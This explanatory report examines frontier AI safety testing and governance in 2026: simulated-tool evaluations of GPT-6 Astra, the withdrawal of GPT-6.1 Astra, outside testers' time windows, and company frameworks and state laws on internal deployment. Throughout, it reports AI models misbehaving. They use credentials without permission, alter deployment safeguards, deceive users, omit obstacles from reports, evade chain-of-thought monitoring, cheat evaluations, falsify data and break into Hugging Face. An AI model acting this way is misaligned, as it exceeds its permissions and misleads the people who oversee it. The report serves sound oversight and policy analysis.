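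For behaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. It was right 92% of the time on the categories where a comparison was possible, and 54% of the time on a set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, it beat the much simpler method of assuming no change since the previous model in only 11 of the 20 categories, and it was no better on the average score chosen in advance. Its main use is therefore to warn of large changes, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

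The simulation's worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the task intended). It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. The same paper argues that a simulation would have exposed this behaviour in GPT-5.1 before release, so the method can apparently find a problem and still get its frequency badly wrong.

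The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve the simulation. But the forecasts came from ChatGPT conversations and left out Codex, where a model does far more with tools and a realistic simulation is harder to build.

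### Simulated tools for Astra

OpenAI tested the harder case before releasing Astra. It used 54,218 tasks that employees had given to Codex, each with at least one tool call and enough surviving data to rebuild the files. In each task, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra took over from the same point. Another language model simulated the tools' responses and could run code in the rebuilt workspace to make them more accurate. Because the responses were simulated, a command to delete a database would not delete a real one.

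| Result on the same 54,218 tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags for serious misbehaviour | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Flags for milder misbehaviour | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Reasoning that showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

"Serious" here means behavior that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it used a service's secret credential to read Slack messages without permission. In another, it changed a safeguard that limited which code could go into the live product. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than Sol, too large a difference to attribute to chance given the counts, but it searched for credentials more often.

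To measure realism, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of sessions and asked it which was real. It chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time. A perfect imitation would score 50%, so the simulation was good but detectable. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested 9.6% of the time, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, though those came from a mixture of models. When OpenAI removed the cases in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, but this filter misses any suspicions the models didn't write down.

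Replaying real work is a clear improvement on purpose-built tests, which look much more artificial. Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples from such tests at a high reasoning setting, and concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour in them were not substantial evidence either way.

Simulated tools cannot fully reproduce the systems they replace. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a paper on customer service agents at the bank Nubank, describes a similar method that simulates any tool able to change something. A batch of 100 simulated conversations took less than ten minutes and revealed failed tool calls before customers encountered them. But the simulation did not test the real systems' behaviour, their delays or the lasting effects of an action, so Nubank combined it with live evaluation.

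Ordinary tasks also give a model few opportunities for its worst behaviour. AISI, the British institute, built simulated hacking challenges in which an internet connection seemed to be open by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In a similar OpenAI test, which planted a target near an extremely hard task, Sol attacked in about 55% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI's result alone would have made Astra seem much safer than it was in AISI's test. But Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be fake, and AISI could not yet tell how much this had influenced its behaviour.

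### GPT-6.1 Astra does not ship

On 28 September, 25 days after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the company had planned to launch it in ChatGPT and Codex in October. The new model was better at finishing difficult tasks without help, but its alignment was worse in two ways.

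The model was more deceptive, in that it did not always tell users truthfully what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, wanted models to be safe during internal development as well as after release.

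This is stronger evidence of a working check than anything in Astra's own release, because the examination stopped a product that was days or weeks from launch. The second fault also concerns access, since a model that tries to use outside services without permission is a poor candidate for a live connection, even if it answers questions well.

Withdrawing GPT-6.1 Astra as a product did not necessarily isolate the model, and it is uncertain whether employees could still use it. OpenAI had taken the stronger step of deactivating the unreleased model that played a key role in the Hugging Face break-in, Fortune (2026) reported.

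OpenAI turned to making later models safer, and the interruption was short. On 7 October, nine days after the cancellation, it published a card for updated versions of its smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) compares the prices of GPT-6.1 Sol with those of the next version, so GPT-6.1 Sol reached customers too. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation.

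OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) again has a section on internal deployment. Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes it briefly in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reporting that OpenAI had been using both models internally with controls similar to those for outside customers. He mentions neither a blocking evaluation nor a restricted first period, so it is unclear whether these two steps, which OpenAI introduced for GPT-6 Astra, still applied in the same form.

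There was reason to keep them. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that it rates "High" for its ability to help improve AI, and the most important use of that ability would be inside the company. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it showed more awareness of being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring. Both new models were also more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. This is a milder form of the dishonesty that had sunk GPT-6.1 Astra, and it is not obvious where OpenAI draws the line between the two.

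### The argument over limited use

OpenAI concluded from the long-running model that a developer should begin with limited access, watch closely and be ready to pause, because "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", as it wrote in July. The model's history supports this, since the existing tests had missed its persistence and staff noticed it only by using the model. OpenAI turned the failures into better tests and found that when the model improved on them, it also behaved more safely in real use.

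Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, attacked the part about watching closely. After OpenAI had failed to notice that its agents were working together, he told Forlini that keeping track of what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring, especially at the frontier". His criticism doesn't refute the principle, but it undermines much of the practical case for it, because limited use is safer than general use only if someone sees the failures in time. OpenAI has since greatly expanded its monitoring.

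Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for reporting its results plainly, but he does not expect the safeguards to hold in the situations where they would matter most. He also thinks that as models get better at recognising tests, an unchanged alignment score means the company is losing ground. That goes a little far, since a score can also stay the same because the model has not changed. His argument still counts against relying on replays and evaluations alone, which partly supports OpenAI's case for observing real use.

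Staged access works best when the first failures are small and reversible. The long-running model's failures were small, though its GitHub submission was not reversible. OpenAI could not count on a mild first failure from Astra, which can break into well-protected systems, so it tightened isolation before widening access.

Other critics object to AI companies making these decisions themselves. Senator Chris Van Hollen had asked OpenAI to reconsider the release of GPT-6 Astra and was still waiting for answers to his questions when the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. He welcomed the cancellation but wrote, in a post reproduced in lamplighter's *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (2026), that without mandatory standards for safety and testing, "we're just trusting the AI giants to do the right thing". In both of OpenAI's cases, the company that wanted to use the model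 also set the tests, judged the results and decided when to restore access.

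## How long outside testers get before release

Senator Van Hollen wanted mandatory testing because AI companies otherwise judge their own models. Outside testers already provide some independent judgement, but they depend on the access developers grant. They had about a week or less with each of several recent models.

Developers often publish only one or two of three facts about outside testing: the date access began, the time spent testing and the version tested. This makes it easy to overstate how much outside testing a model had. Testers who receive a model four weeks before release may spend only one of those weeks testing it, and the developer may change the weights after they finish.

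### The windows, model by model

Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the testing periods that developers and testers had made public by June 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and Chen made spot checks and corrections and advised readers to consult the original documents. At least one reference seems to be wrong. Chen credits a sentence about Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Stein et al.", but it appears in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Both give the same figure, less than a week.

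The table combines the main entries from Chen's list with three models released since June 2026. Brackets show the number of days from the start of access to release, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Model and release | Tester | Access began | Time spent testing | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | OpenAI's outside red teamers | Early March (about 70) | – | Several snapshots |
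| o1-preview, 12 Sept 2024 | METR | 3 Sept (9) | 6 days | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 Feb 2025 | METR | – | Mostly one week | – |
| GPT-4.5, Feb 2025 | METR | – | At most 7 days, the length of access | Earlier snapshot |
| o3, 16 Apr 2025 | METR | – | 15 days or three weeks | – |
| GPT-5, 7 Aug 2025 | METR | 10 July (28) | Three weeks | Testers in general had early snapshots and launch candidates |
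| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 Sept 2025 | AISI | 22 Sept (7) | Under a week | Early snapshot |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Nov 2025 | METR | 4 Nov | Two weeks | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 Nov 2025 | AISI | By 13 Nov (at least 11) | 8 days | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 Feb 2026 | AISI | – | 3 working days | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 Feb 2026 | Apollo Research | 24 Jan (12) | Less than the 12 days | Two snapshots |
| GPT-5.5, Apr 2026 | SecureBio | By 2 Apr (about three weeks) | 8 days | Two earlier snapshots |
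| GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 July 2026 | METR | By 26 June (at least 13) | – | Final version |
| Claude Opus 5, 24 July 2026 | AISI | – | – | Earlier snapshots |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 Sept 2026 | Apollo Research | – | 3 days | Near-final version |

Published figures can disagree. OpenAI's system card gives 15 days for METR's work on o3, while METR wrote that it took three weeks. Chen also warned that many developers did not publish how long their outside tests lasted, so the models with published figures may not be typical.

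METR has tested other recent models. Anthropic reported that METR's findings on the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 generation agreed with Anthropic's own conclusion about automated AI research, and it reported the same for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 dated 22 September 2026.

### GPT-5 and the direction of the trend

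METR's time with OpenAI's models grew between 2024 and mid-2025, then fell back, but stayed above its 2024 level. METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024, a week with GPT-4.5 the following February, two to three weeks with o3 and three weeks with GPT-5. It received its first GPT-5 snapshot on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before release. It had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November.

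According to Chen, GPT-5 apparently had the longest documented testing window of any recent model. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked the companies and got different figures. OpenAI replied that no outside evaluator had continuous access to GPT-5 for more than three weeks before release. METR spent about that long testing, so its access may have ended or paused before release day. Google reported three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI more than five weeks for Grok 4.

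If these answers are right, GPT-5's window was not the longest of 2025. But neither Google nor xAI named its testers, which makes the figures hard for outsiders to confirm. Google's testers also worked with a preview version from May, and customers had been able to use an experimental Gemini 2.5 Pro since March.

OpenAI told the institute that it had deployed GPT-5 broadly among its own staff before outside testing finished. The testing window was fairly generous, but testing still ended too late to protect OpenAI's own systems from the model. xAI reported that its outside tests finished before broad internal use.

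Anthropic consistently gave outside testers little time. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic described the arrangement for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". AISI had slightly longer with Opus 4.5, but only three working days with Opus 4.6. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had one week with each of the two Opus models.

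Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that some testers were getting days instead of weeks. This matches Apollo's experience with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI delayed the model for 27 days while it tightened security, but said Apollo's entire testing period was three days. Models with greater potential for harm evidently do not always get more outside testing.

### The Financial Times report

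In April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times published complaints from eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside. According to TechBriefly (2025), they had "just days" for evaluations that they thought would normally take several months. They said OpenAI's tests had become less thorough and didn't have enough time or resources. One person testing o3 said, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important."

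GPT-4's outside testers had six months to review it and discovered some of its concerning capabilities only after two months. A tester with one week would have missed them. The comparison is not entirely fair, because GPT-4's testers were exploring a new kind of system, while today's testers start with methods they have already built. But these methods mainly detect the problems their designers anticipated.

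The published testing periods only partly support the complaint. METR tested o3 for at least 15 days, which is far less than six months but more than "just days". Other testers, or OpenAI's own staff, may have had less time.

In its general account of outside testing, OpenAI says these assessments add other perspectives and methods to its own extensive tests. On this view, a model could be tested extensively overall even if outside testers had little time with it. But the complaints were also about how thorough OpenAI's tests were in general, and more outside testing would be one way to check whether those complaints were justified.

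### Apollo's decision on Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received one snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less time to test than these dates suggest.

Apollo gave no formal assessment. According to Anthropic's system card, as quoted by Chen, Apollo expected that developing the experiments it needed "would have taken a significant amount of time". That time was for designing and building new tests, which takes much longer than running existing ones.

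Apollo's later work on Astra suggests why new experiments were necessary. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra voiced suspicions of being tested in 50.6% of samples. Apollo gave its good behaviour little weight, partly because of these suspicions and partly because the testing period was short. When a model suspects it is being tested, the tester has to make its scenarios more convincing before it can learn much from the results.

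Apollo's decision to withhold its opinion was probably more useful than a thin report, because readers might have taken a finding of "no serious problems" as approval. But it did not delay the release, since Anthropic was free to go ahead without Apollo's opinion.

### Twenty business days

Two documents from 2025 provide a basis for comparing testing periods. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls 20 business days or more "appropriate" for most of the large-scale risks it covers and most ways of testing for them. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, calls at least 20 business days "often necessary" for assessing substantially novel systems.

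Most of the testing windows in the table fall well short of the benchmark of 20 business days. METR got access to GPT-5 exactly four weeks, or 20 business days, before release, but its evaluation took three weeks, or about 15 business days. AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, which is 15% of the benchmark. GPT-4o's red teaming probably exceeded 20 days, and so did Grok 4's outside testing if xAI's answer is accurate.

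Neither text sets a minimum for every model. Charnock and colleagues in one passage describe the Code as requiring 20 days for most evaluations, but the wording Chen quotes is softer. A developer could plausibly argue that some small updates to familiar models need less time, but Apollo would have needed new experiments to assess Opus 4.6.

Besides delaying release, a longer window can leave the test results out of date. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change so much during the 20 days that the testers' version no longer resembles the one customers get. The developer can avoid this by freezing the model until the tests are over, or reduce the problem by giving testers early snapshots first and the release candidate later, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. METR had the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol at least 13 days before general release, so its findings clearly applied to the product.

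### What testers had to work with

The number of days says little without knowing what testers could do in them. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three depths of access.

- With black-box access, testers send the model prompts and read its output. They may also see its reasoning, or use versions without some of the safeguards.
- Grey-box access adds limited information from inside the model, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word, and may allow testers to train it further on their own data.
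- White-box access lets testers inspect and change the model's internal activity directly.

Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators often have only black-box access. They recommend grey-box access for releases with a significant jump in ability, and white-box access when the decision to release depends on the tests. Developers worry most about leaks, because testers with deeper access could work out how the company built the model. Charnock and colleagues think developers can mostly manage this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and limiting what each tester can see.

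OpenAI gave some of GPT-5's testers a version with the safety filters off and another without training to refuse harmful requests. Such versions can reveal abilities that refusals would hide but a determined user might still bring out. Google's testers had Gemini 2.5 Pro with the filters off. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had the model's raw reasoning, a "railfree" version and a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning on only two of its three days of testing. It couldn't read Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

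How fast testers can query a model can matter as much as how long they have it. According to Axios, testers often share a single connection and quickly reach its request limit. Apollo had a fast connection to Astra and ran it 10,000 times on one simulated research task. Astra falsified data in 17 of those runs (0.17%), whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. With only 100 runs of Astra, Apollo would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification (0.9983¹⁰⁰).

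Deeper access can also partly make up for a short testing window. If testers can see the probabilities behind each answer, they need fewer repetitions to estimate how likely the model is to give it. Extra documents help less when time is short, because testers don't have time to study them.

Outside testers are not fully independent. METR evaluated Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that were based on confidential information. It also warned that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on a company's "good side" because access is voluntary. He thought this explained the short windows and limited connections.

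### What a week leaves out

Charnock and colleagues argue that testers given one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. These testers can run public benchmarks and attack the model with familiar techniques, but they usually cannot design new methods, build software that brings out the model's full ability, or repeat tests that failed.

Short tests can still find flaws in a model's safeguards, but checking that a fix works requires another round of testing. AISI needed only six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a way around its safeguards that works across many kinds of request. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, and its own outside testing campaigns found that the final configuration blocked all the verified serious attacks on it. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that AISI could not properly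 test that configuration.

The same applies to the safeguards on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic reported that one contractor spent roughly 100 hours attacking them and another about 16, and neither found a universal way past them. The results are useful, but 16 hours is only two working days, and criminals can keep trying for months after release. The contractors also tested an earlier snapshot of the model, though Anthropic expects the safeguards to behave much the same on the final version.

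METR's work on Sol shows a different limit. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model can complete half the time. Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. It exploited faults in the test environment, for instance to reveal hidden tests.

| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
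|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based that judgment partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. A few more days with the same tasks would not have settled the matter, because METR needed harder tasks that the model could not cheat on.

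The cheating METR found was important. Two weeks after its report, agents in OpenAI's July test, some of them running on Sol, broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how a scoring program worked. METR had seen a milder form of this behaviour, but its test used prepared software tasks and could not show what many agents would do together with a route to the internet.

Harder tests are expensive to build. Chris Canal, the head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a more difficult version of one hacking benchmark would require unpublished software flaws. One flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Testers have to start this kind of work long before a particular model arrives.

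Outside testers cannot answer some questions however long they have before release. METR wrote that testers cannot establish in an ordinary pre-release evaluation whether further training would make a model behave better or only teach it to evade monitoring, because this takes deep access to the company's internal systems. Models may also get better at recognising tests faster than testers can make the tests realistic. Opus 5 was right 95% of the time when AISI asked it to tell real records of use from artificial copies, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7. AISI therefore could not be confident that Opus 5's good behaviour in tests would carry over to real use. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, thinks that release is no longer the important barrier, since a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests.

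### Releases without a test of their own

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers Thinking, but Pro had no card of its own. Parv Mahajan and a co-author pointed this out in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026; "SOTA" means state of the art). They had noticed a similar gap by accident, when they spent $6,000 running a biology test on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking and got a noticeably better result.

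They first treated Pro as a separate model, but later added a correction. Pro is probably the Thinking model with extra software that lets it work through a problem several times in parallel and choose the best answer. OpenAI had also been releasing such versions without separate system cards since at least o3-pro. The case is less serious than the title suggests, because the underlying model went through safety tests.

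OpenAI treats the ordinary model's results as a guide to the Pro version. For GPT-5.5, it called them "strong proxies" and said it tests Pro separately where the extra computing power could materially affect the risk. It had tested GPT-5 Pro on biology for that reason. Mahajan and the co-author found no public safety results at all for GPT-5.4 Pro, though OpenAI may have run tests without publishing them.

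GPT-5.4 Thinking is a reasonable proxy for Pro in tests of willingness to refuse, which should not change much when a model makes several attempts. It is a weaker proxy in tests of dangerous abilities, because customers pay for Pro to solve problems that the ordinary version cannot. Testing the ordinary version may therefore underestimate Pro's abilities, just as testing without tools would. The gap may have made little practical difference in cybersecurity, because OpenAI had already applied its safeguards for "High" ability to GPT-5.4 Thinking. A better score from Pro would have required stronger safeguards only if it reached the "Critical" level.

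Other releases had less testing than this. In a comparison published in November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside safety tests before release for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek-R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. METR tested R1 without DeepSeek's involvement and published its report on 5 March 2025. By then the weights had been public for 44 days, and anyone who had downloaded them could already have connected the model to the internet.

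## What company rules and laws require before access

Neither companies' published safety frameworks nor the laws on frontier AI require a developer to keep a new model offline for a minimum time. Most of the rules apply when a model reaches a certain level of ability or when the company releases it, and connecting the model to the internet seldom triggers a check.

A safety framework is a company's plan for testing its models for severe risks and deciding which safeguards they need. Anthropic introduced the first in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Lawmakers borrowed from these frameworks. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes them as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the European Union. Unsurprisingly, the laws have similar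 gaps.

The table's entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe the versions that METR compared in December 2025.

| Rule | Event that triggers a check | Role of tools or network access | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Release of a much more capable model, or a finding that an internal model adds significant risk | Not a trigger | None |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2 (rewrite announced) | "High" ability before release, "Critical" ability during development | Part of one definition of dangerous ability | None |
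| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | A critical level of ability, before release and before some large-scale internal use | Not a trigger | None |
| Meta's Frontier AI Framework | High risk before release, critical risk during development | Not a trigger | None |
| xAI's Risk Management Framework | Dangerous ability before release | Not a trigger | None |
| California's SB 53 | Release, and extensive internal use under the developer's own framework | Not a trigger | None |
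| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publication duties and serious incidents | None reported | None reported |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Similar duties, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | None reported | None reported |
| EU Code of Practice | Release in the EU, with lighter checks earlier | One possible trigger for the lighter checks | No wait, but 20 business days of testing is "appropriate" for most risks |
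| US federal framework (voluntary) | Planned release to trusted partners | Unpublished | None; the government gets at most 30 days |

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic issued five versions of its scaling policy between February and July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed the last as current on 2 December. That version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires the company to publish a general risk report every three to six months. The company must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed. For a model used only internally, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

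Those 30 days run from the determination, not from the first use by staff. Suppose employees begin using a model as an agent on 1 April and the company decides on 10 April that it is unusually risky. The analysis is due on 10 May, when staff will have been using the model for 39 days. If the company takes longer to decide, the analysis is due later. The policy defines only large-scale, fully autonomous research by a model as risky enough. Anthropic has to judge whether any lesser use is too, and it can keep using the model while it decides.

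Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy tied checks more closely to training. In the second version, of October 2024, Anthropic promised a comprehensive assessment whenever effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements made after pretraining. In the first version, the time limit was three months. GovAI recounts that Anthropic also promised at first to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of ability.

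The 2026 versions separate what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay developing or deploying a highly capable model in certain cases, for instance if it has a clear lead or if all its competitors have strong safety measures. The company's argument has some force against a long pause in development, but much less against a hold of a few days before staff use a model, which would hardly change which developers are ahead.

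Anthropic's policy does not require the review before internal deployment that followed from the 24-hour check of Mythos Preview. It does require the company to either keep the risk mitigations described in its risk reports or disclose noteworthy changes to them. The August report has a section on the review, so if the review counts as a mitigation, Anthropic may drop it but would have to disclose that.

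OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with High ability before deploying it. A model with Critical ability also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. The framework also covers significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they advance the frontier of ability. This broader coverage suits the events of 2026 better than a rule about release alone, but it only works if the company recognises the ability in time. GPT-6 Astra was already running in OpenAI's research systems when the company first realised, in August, that it could not rule out the Critical level.

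The framework defines a model as having Critical biological ability if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human help. Tools are part of this test of ability, but the framework sets no condition on connecting a model to them.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company had told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. On 1 September, 14 days after announcing the rewrite, it concluded that Astra had reached that level. It is unclear whether the new version was ready by then, or whether it will include the stricter controls on sandboxes and network access that OpenAI was introducing at the same time.

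A critic had already questioned how much the existing version commits OpenAI to. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, calls its attention to misaligned models in internal use much better than the single sentence on alignment in the previous version. But it finds the proposed safeguards inadequate and points out that OpenAI did not specify how sure it must be that they work. OpenAI promises to reduce risk "sufficiently", but almost any measure can meet that promise if OpenAI also decides what is sufficient.

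### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's framework sets critical capability levels for misuse, AI research and misalignment. These are the minimum abilities at which a model could cause severe harm without mitigation. In version 3.0, published in September 2025, the company extended its safety reviews from external releases to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Some staff use therefore requires a review first, though the "large-scale" condition allows a good deal of smaller use without one.

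Meta's framework comes closest to a rule about who may access a dangerous model. METR quotes the company as promising to "stop development" if a model reaches the critical level and Meta cannot reduce the risk. If a model reaches the high level, Meta does not release it and limits access to a core research team. However, the thresholds depend on whether the model would help people carry out cyberattacks or attacks with chemical and biological weapons, so a model that acts recklessly on its own might not reach them.

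xAI's framework is the loosest of the five. It describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". METR's comparison lists xAI among the companies with conditions for halting a release, but not among those with conditions for halting development or a schedule for evaluations. A company can still be more careful than its framework requires. xAI, for instance, reported finishing its outside tests before broad internal use of Grok 4, which OpenAI did not do with GPT-5.

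Most rules on network access are operating rules, such as OpenAI's use of a stored version of the web for training and Anthropic's use of offline sandboxes for hacking tests. They are more specific than anything in the frameworks, but easier to change. Anthropic's board must approve any change to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. Neither company seems to have announced a comparable procedure for changing its network rules.

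### What companies told the survey

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai what testing they required before broad internal deployment. OpenAI referred to the Critical level and said none of its models had reached it, so its answer named no requirement that applied to any model its staff were using. Another company said it had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment, and a third said it required the same effort for internal and external use.

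A second question was about safeguards. Two companies let only staff with a research need use helpful-only models, which are versions not trained to refuse harmful requests, and only for a limited time. One also kept records of all internal use for at least 30 days, and the other had protections against misuse while the model was running. A third company answered that its safeguards depended on the product, the type of harm and the use. No company chose the options for analysing all internal use for abnormal activity or for monitoring it live.

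These are the companies' own descriptions, and a multiple-choice form captures little detail. Still, the gap in the answers mattered a year later, when agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got past restrictions and the companies often found out afterwards. OpenAI began monitoring all of Astra's tool use in August 2026, a practice that would have been unusual among the 2025 answers.

### State laws and the European code

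California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. This makes a company's own promises legally binding, so the state can enforce a framework without deciding what should be in it.

The law requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model by the day it deploys the model. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, except when the access is mainly for developing or evaluating it. Staff use and outside testing therefore do not count as deployment.

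The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to use a model extensively inside the company. It must also cover the risk that a model will get around oversight during this use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. This gives the state some knowledge of models the public hasn't heard of. However, the summary can arrive long after staff have started using a model, and the law doesn't require the state's approval.

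Developers must report some incidents within 15 days, even before a model's release. These include cases in which a model deceives its developer to defeat monitoring or controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An early model that hides its edits from the change history, as one at Anthropic did, might fall under this rule, though it would be debatable whether it met the condition about catastrophic risk.

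New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows California's law, so its treatment of internal use is probably similar. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An annual audit can show whether a company followed its own procedure before giving staff access to a model, but several newer models may have replaced that one by the time of the audit.

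The duties in the EU's AI Act apply when a company places a model on the European market. They do not cover a company's purely internal use of its own model if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. An AI company that uses a new model to write the code for its public chatbot might not qualify for this exception.

The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, requires testing earlier. Signatories run lighter tests during development, at trigger points they choose, and a full assessment before release. The trigger points can depend on training compute, the stage of development, who has access to the model, or its "affordances", a term that includes tools. This is the closest any of these rules comes to a check on connecting a model to the internet. A signatory could schedule a test just before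 a model first gets a browser, but it could also schedule tests only by compute, such as one at every doubling, regardless of when the model gets a browser.

OpenAI and Anthropic both keep their legal documents partly separate from their best-known promises. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its summary for the European code, while its *Preparedness Framework* also covers practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic addresses the definitions in laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. Regulators may therefore be unable to enforce some promises in the better-known documents.

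### The federal arrangement

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents as an alternative to "overly burdensome regulation". The order sets up a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the first trusted partners receive it. Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that developers can also ask about models still under development.

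The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could give the government only two, and it could also decline to take part. The test period comes before a limited release, which is earlier than most other rules require, but it need not come before staff use. If employees began using a model on 1 April and trusted partners were to receive it on 15 May, a 30-day government test would start on 15 April, two weeks after staff use began.

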